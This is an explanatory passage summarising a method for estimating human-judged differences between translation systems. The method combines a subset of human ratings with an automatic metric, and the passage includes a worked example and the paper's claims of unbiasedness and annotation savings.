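Organisers do not have to choose between a biased automatic ranking and an expensive human one. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose having people rate some segments and using a metric on the rest. To compare two systems, they estimate the true difference $\delta$ in human scores as

$$\hat{\delta} = \lambda F_{\text{unrated}} + \left(Y_{\text{rated}} - \lambda F_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

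Here $F$ is the average difference between the two systems on the metric, $Y$ is the average difference in human scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the metric puts system A ahead by 5 points on the unrated segments and by 4 on the rated ones, where human raters put it ahead by 1. The estimate is $5 + (1 - 4) = 2$. The term in brackets removes the 3 points by which the metric overstates A's lead on the rated segments. If A's developers had trained on the metric, the resulting inflation would appear in both sets of segments and cancel out on average, provided the rated segments are a random sample.

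Gao and colleagues prove that for any fixed $\lambda$ their estimate is unbiased however bad the metric is, though a bad metric saves fewer human ratings. When unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, the share of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the metric's differences and the human differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves 36%. Even a metric that tends to favour the wrong translation can help, since $\lambda$ can be negative. On six WMT datasets, the method needed fewer ratings than human evaluation alone. MintAdjust, which corrects an affected metric using other metrics, does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, because the other metrics may share the error.
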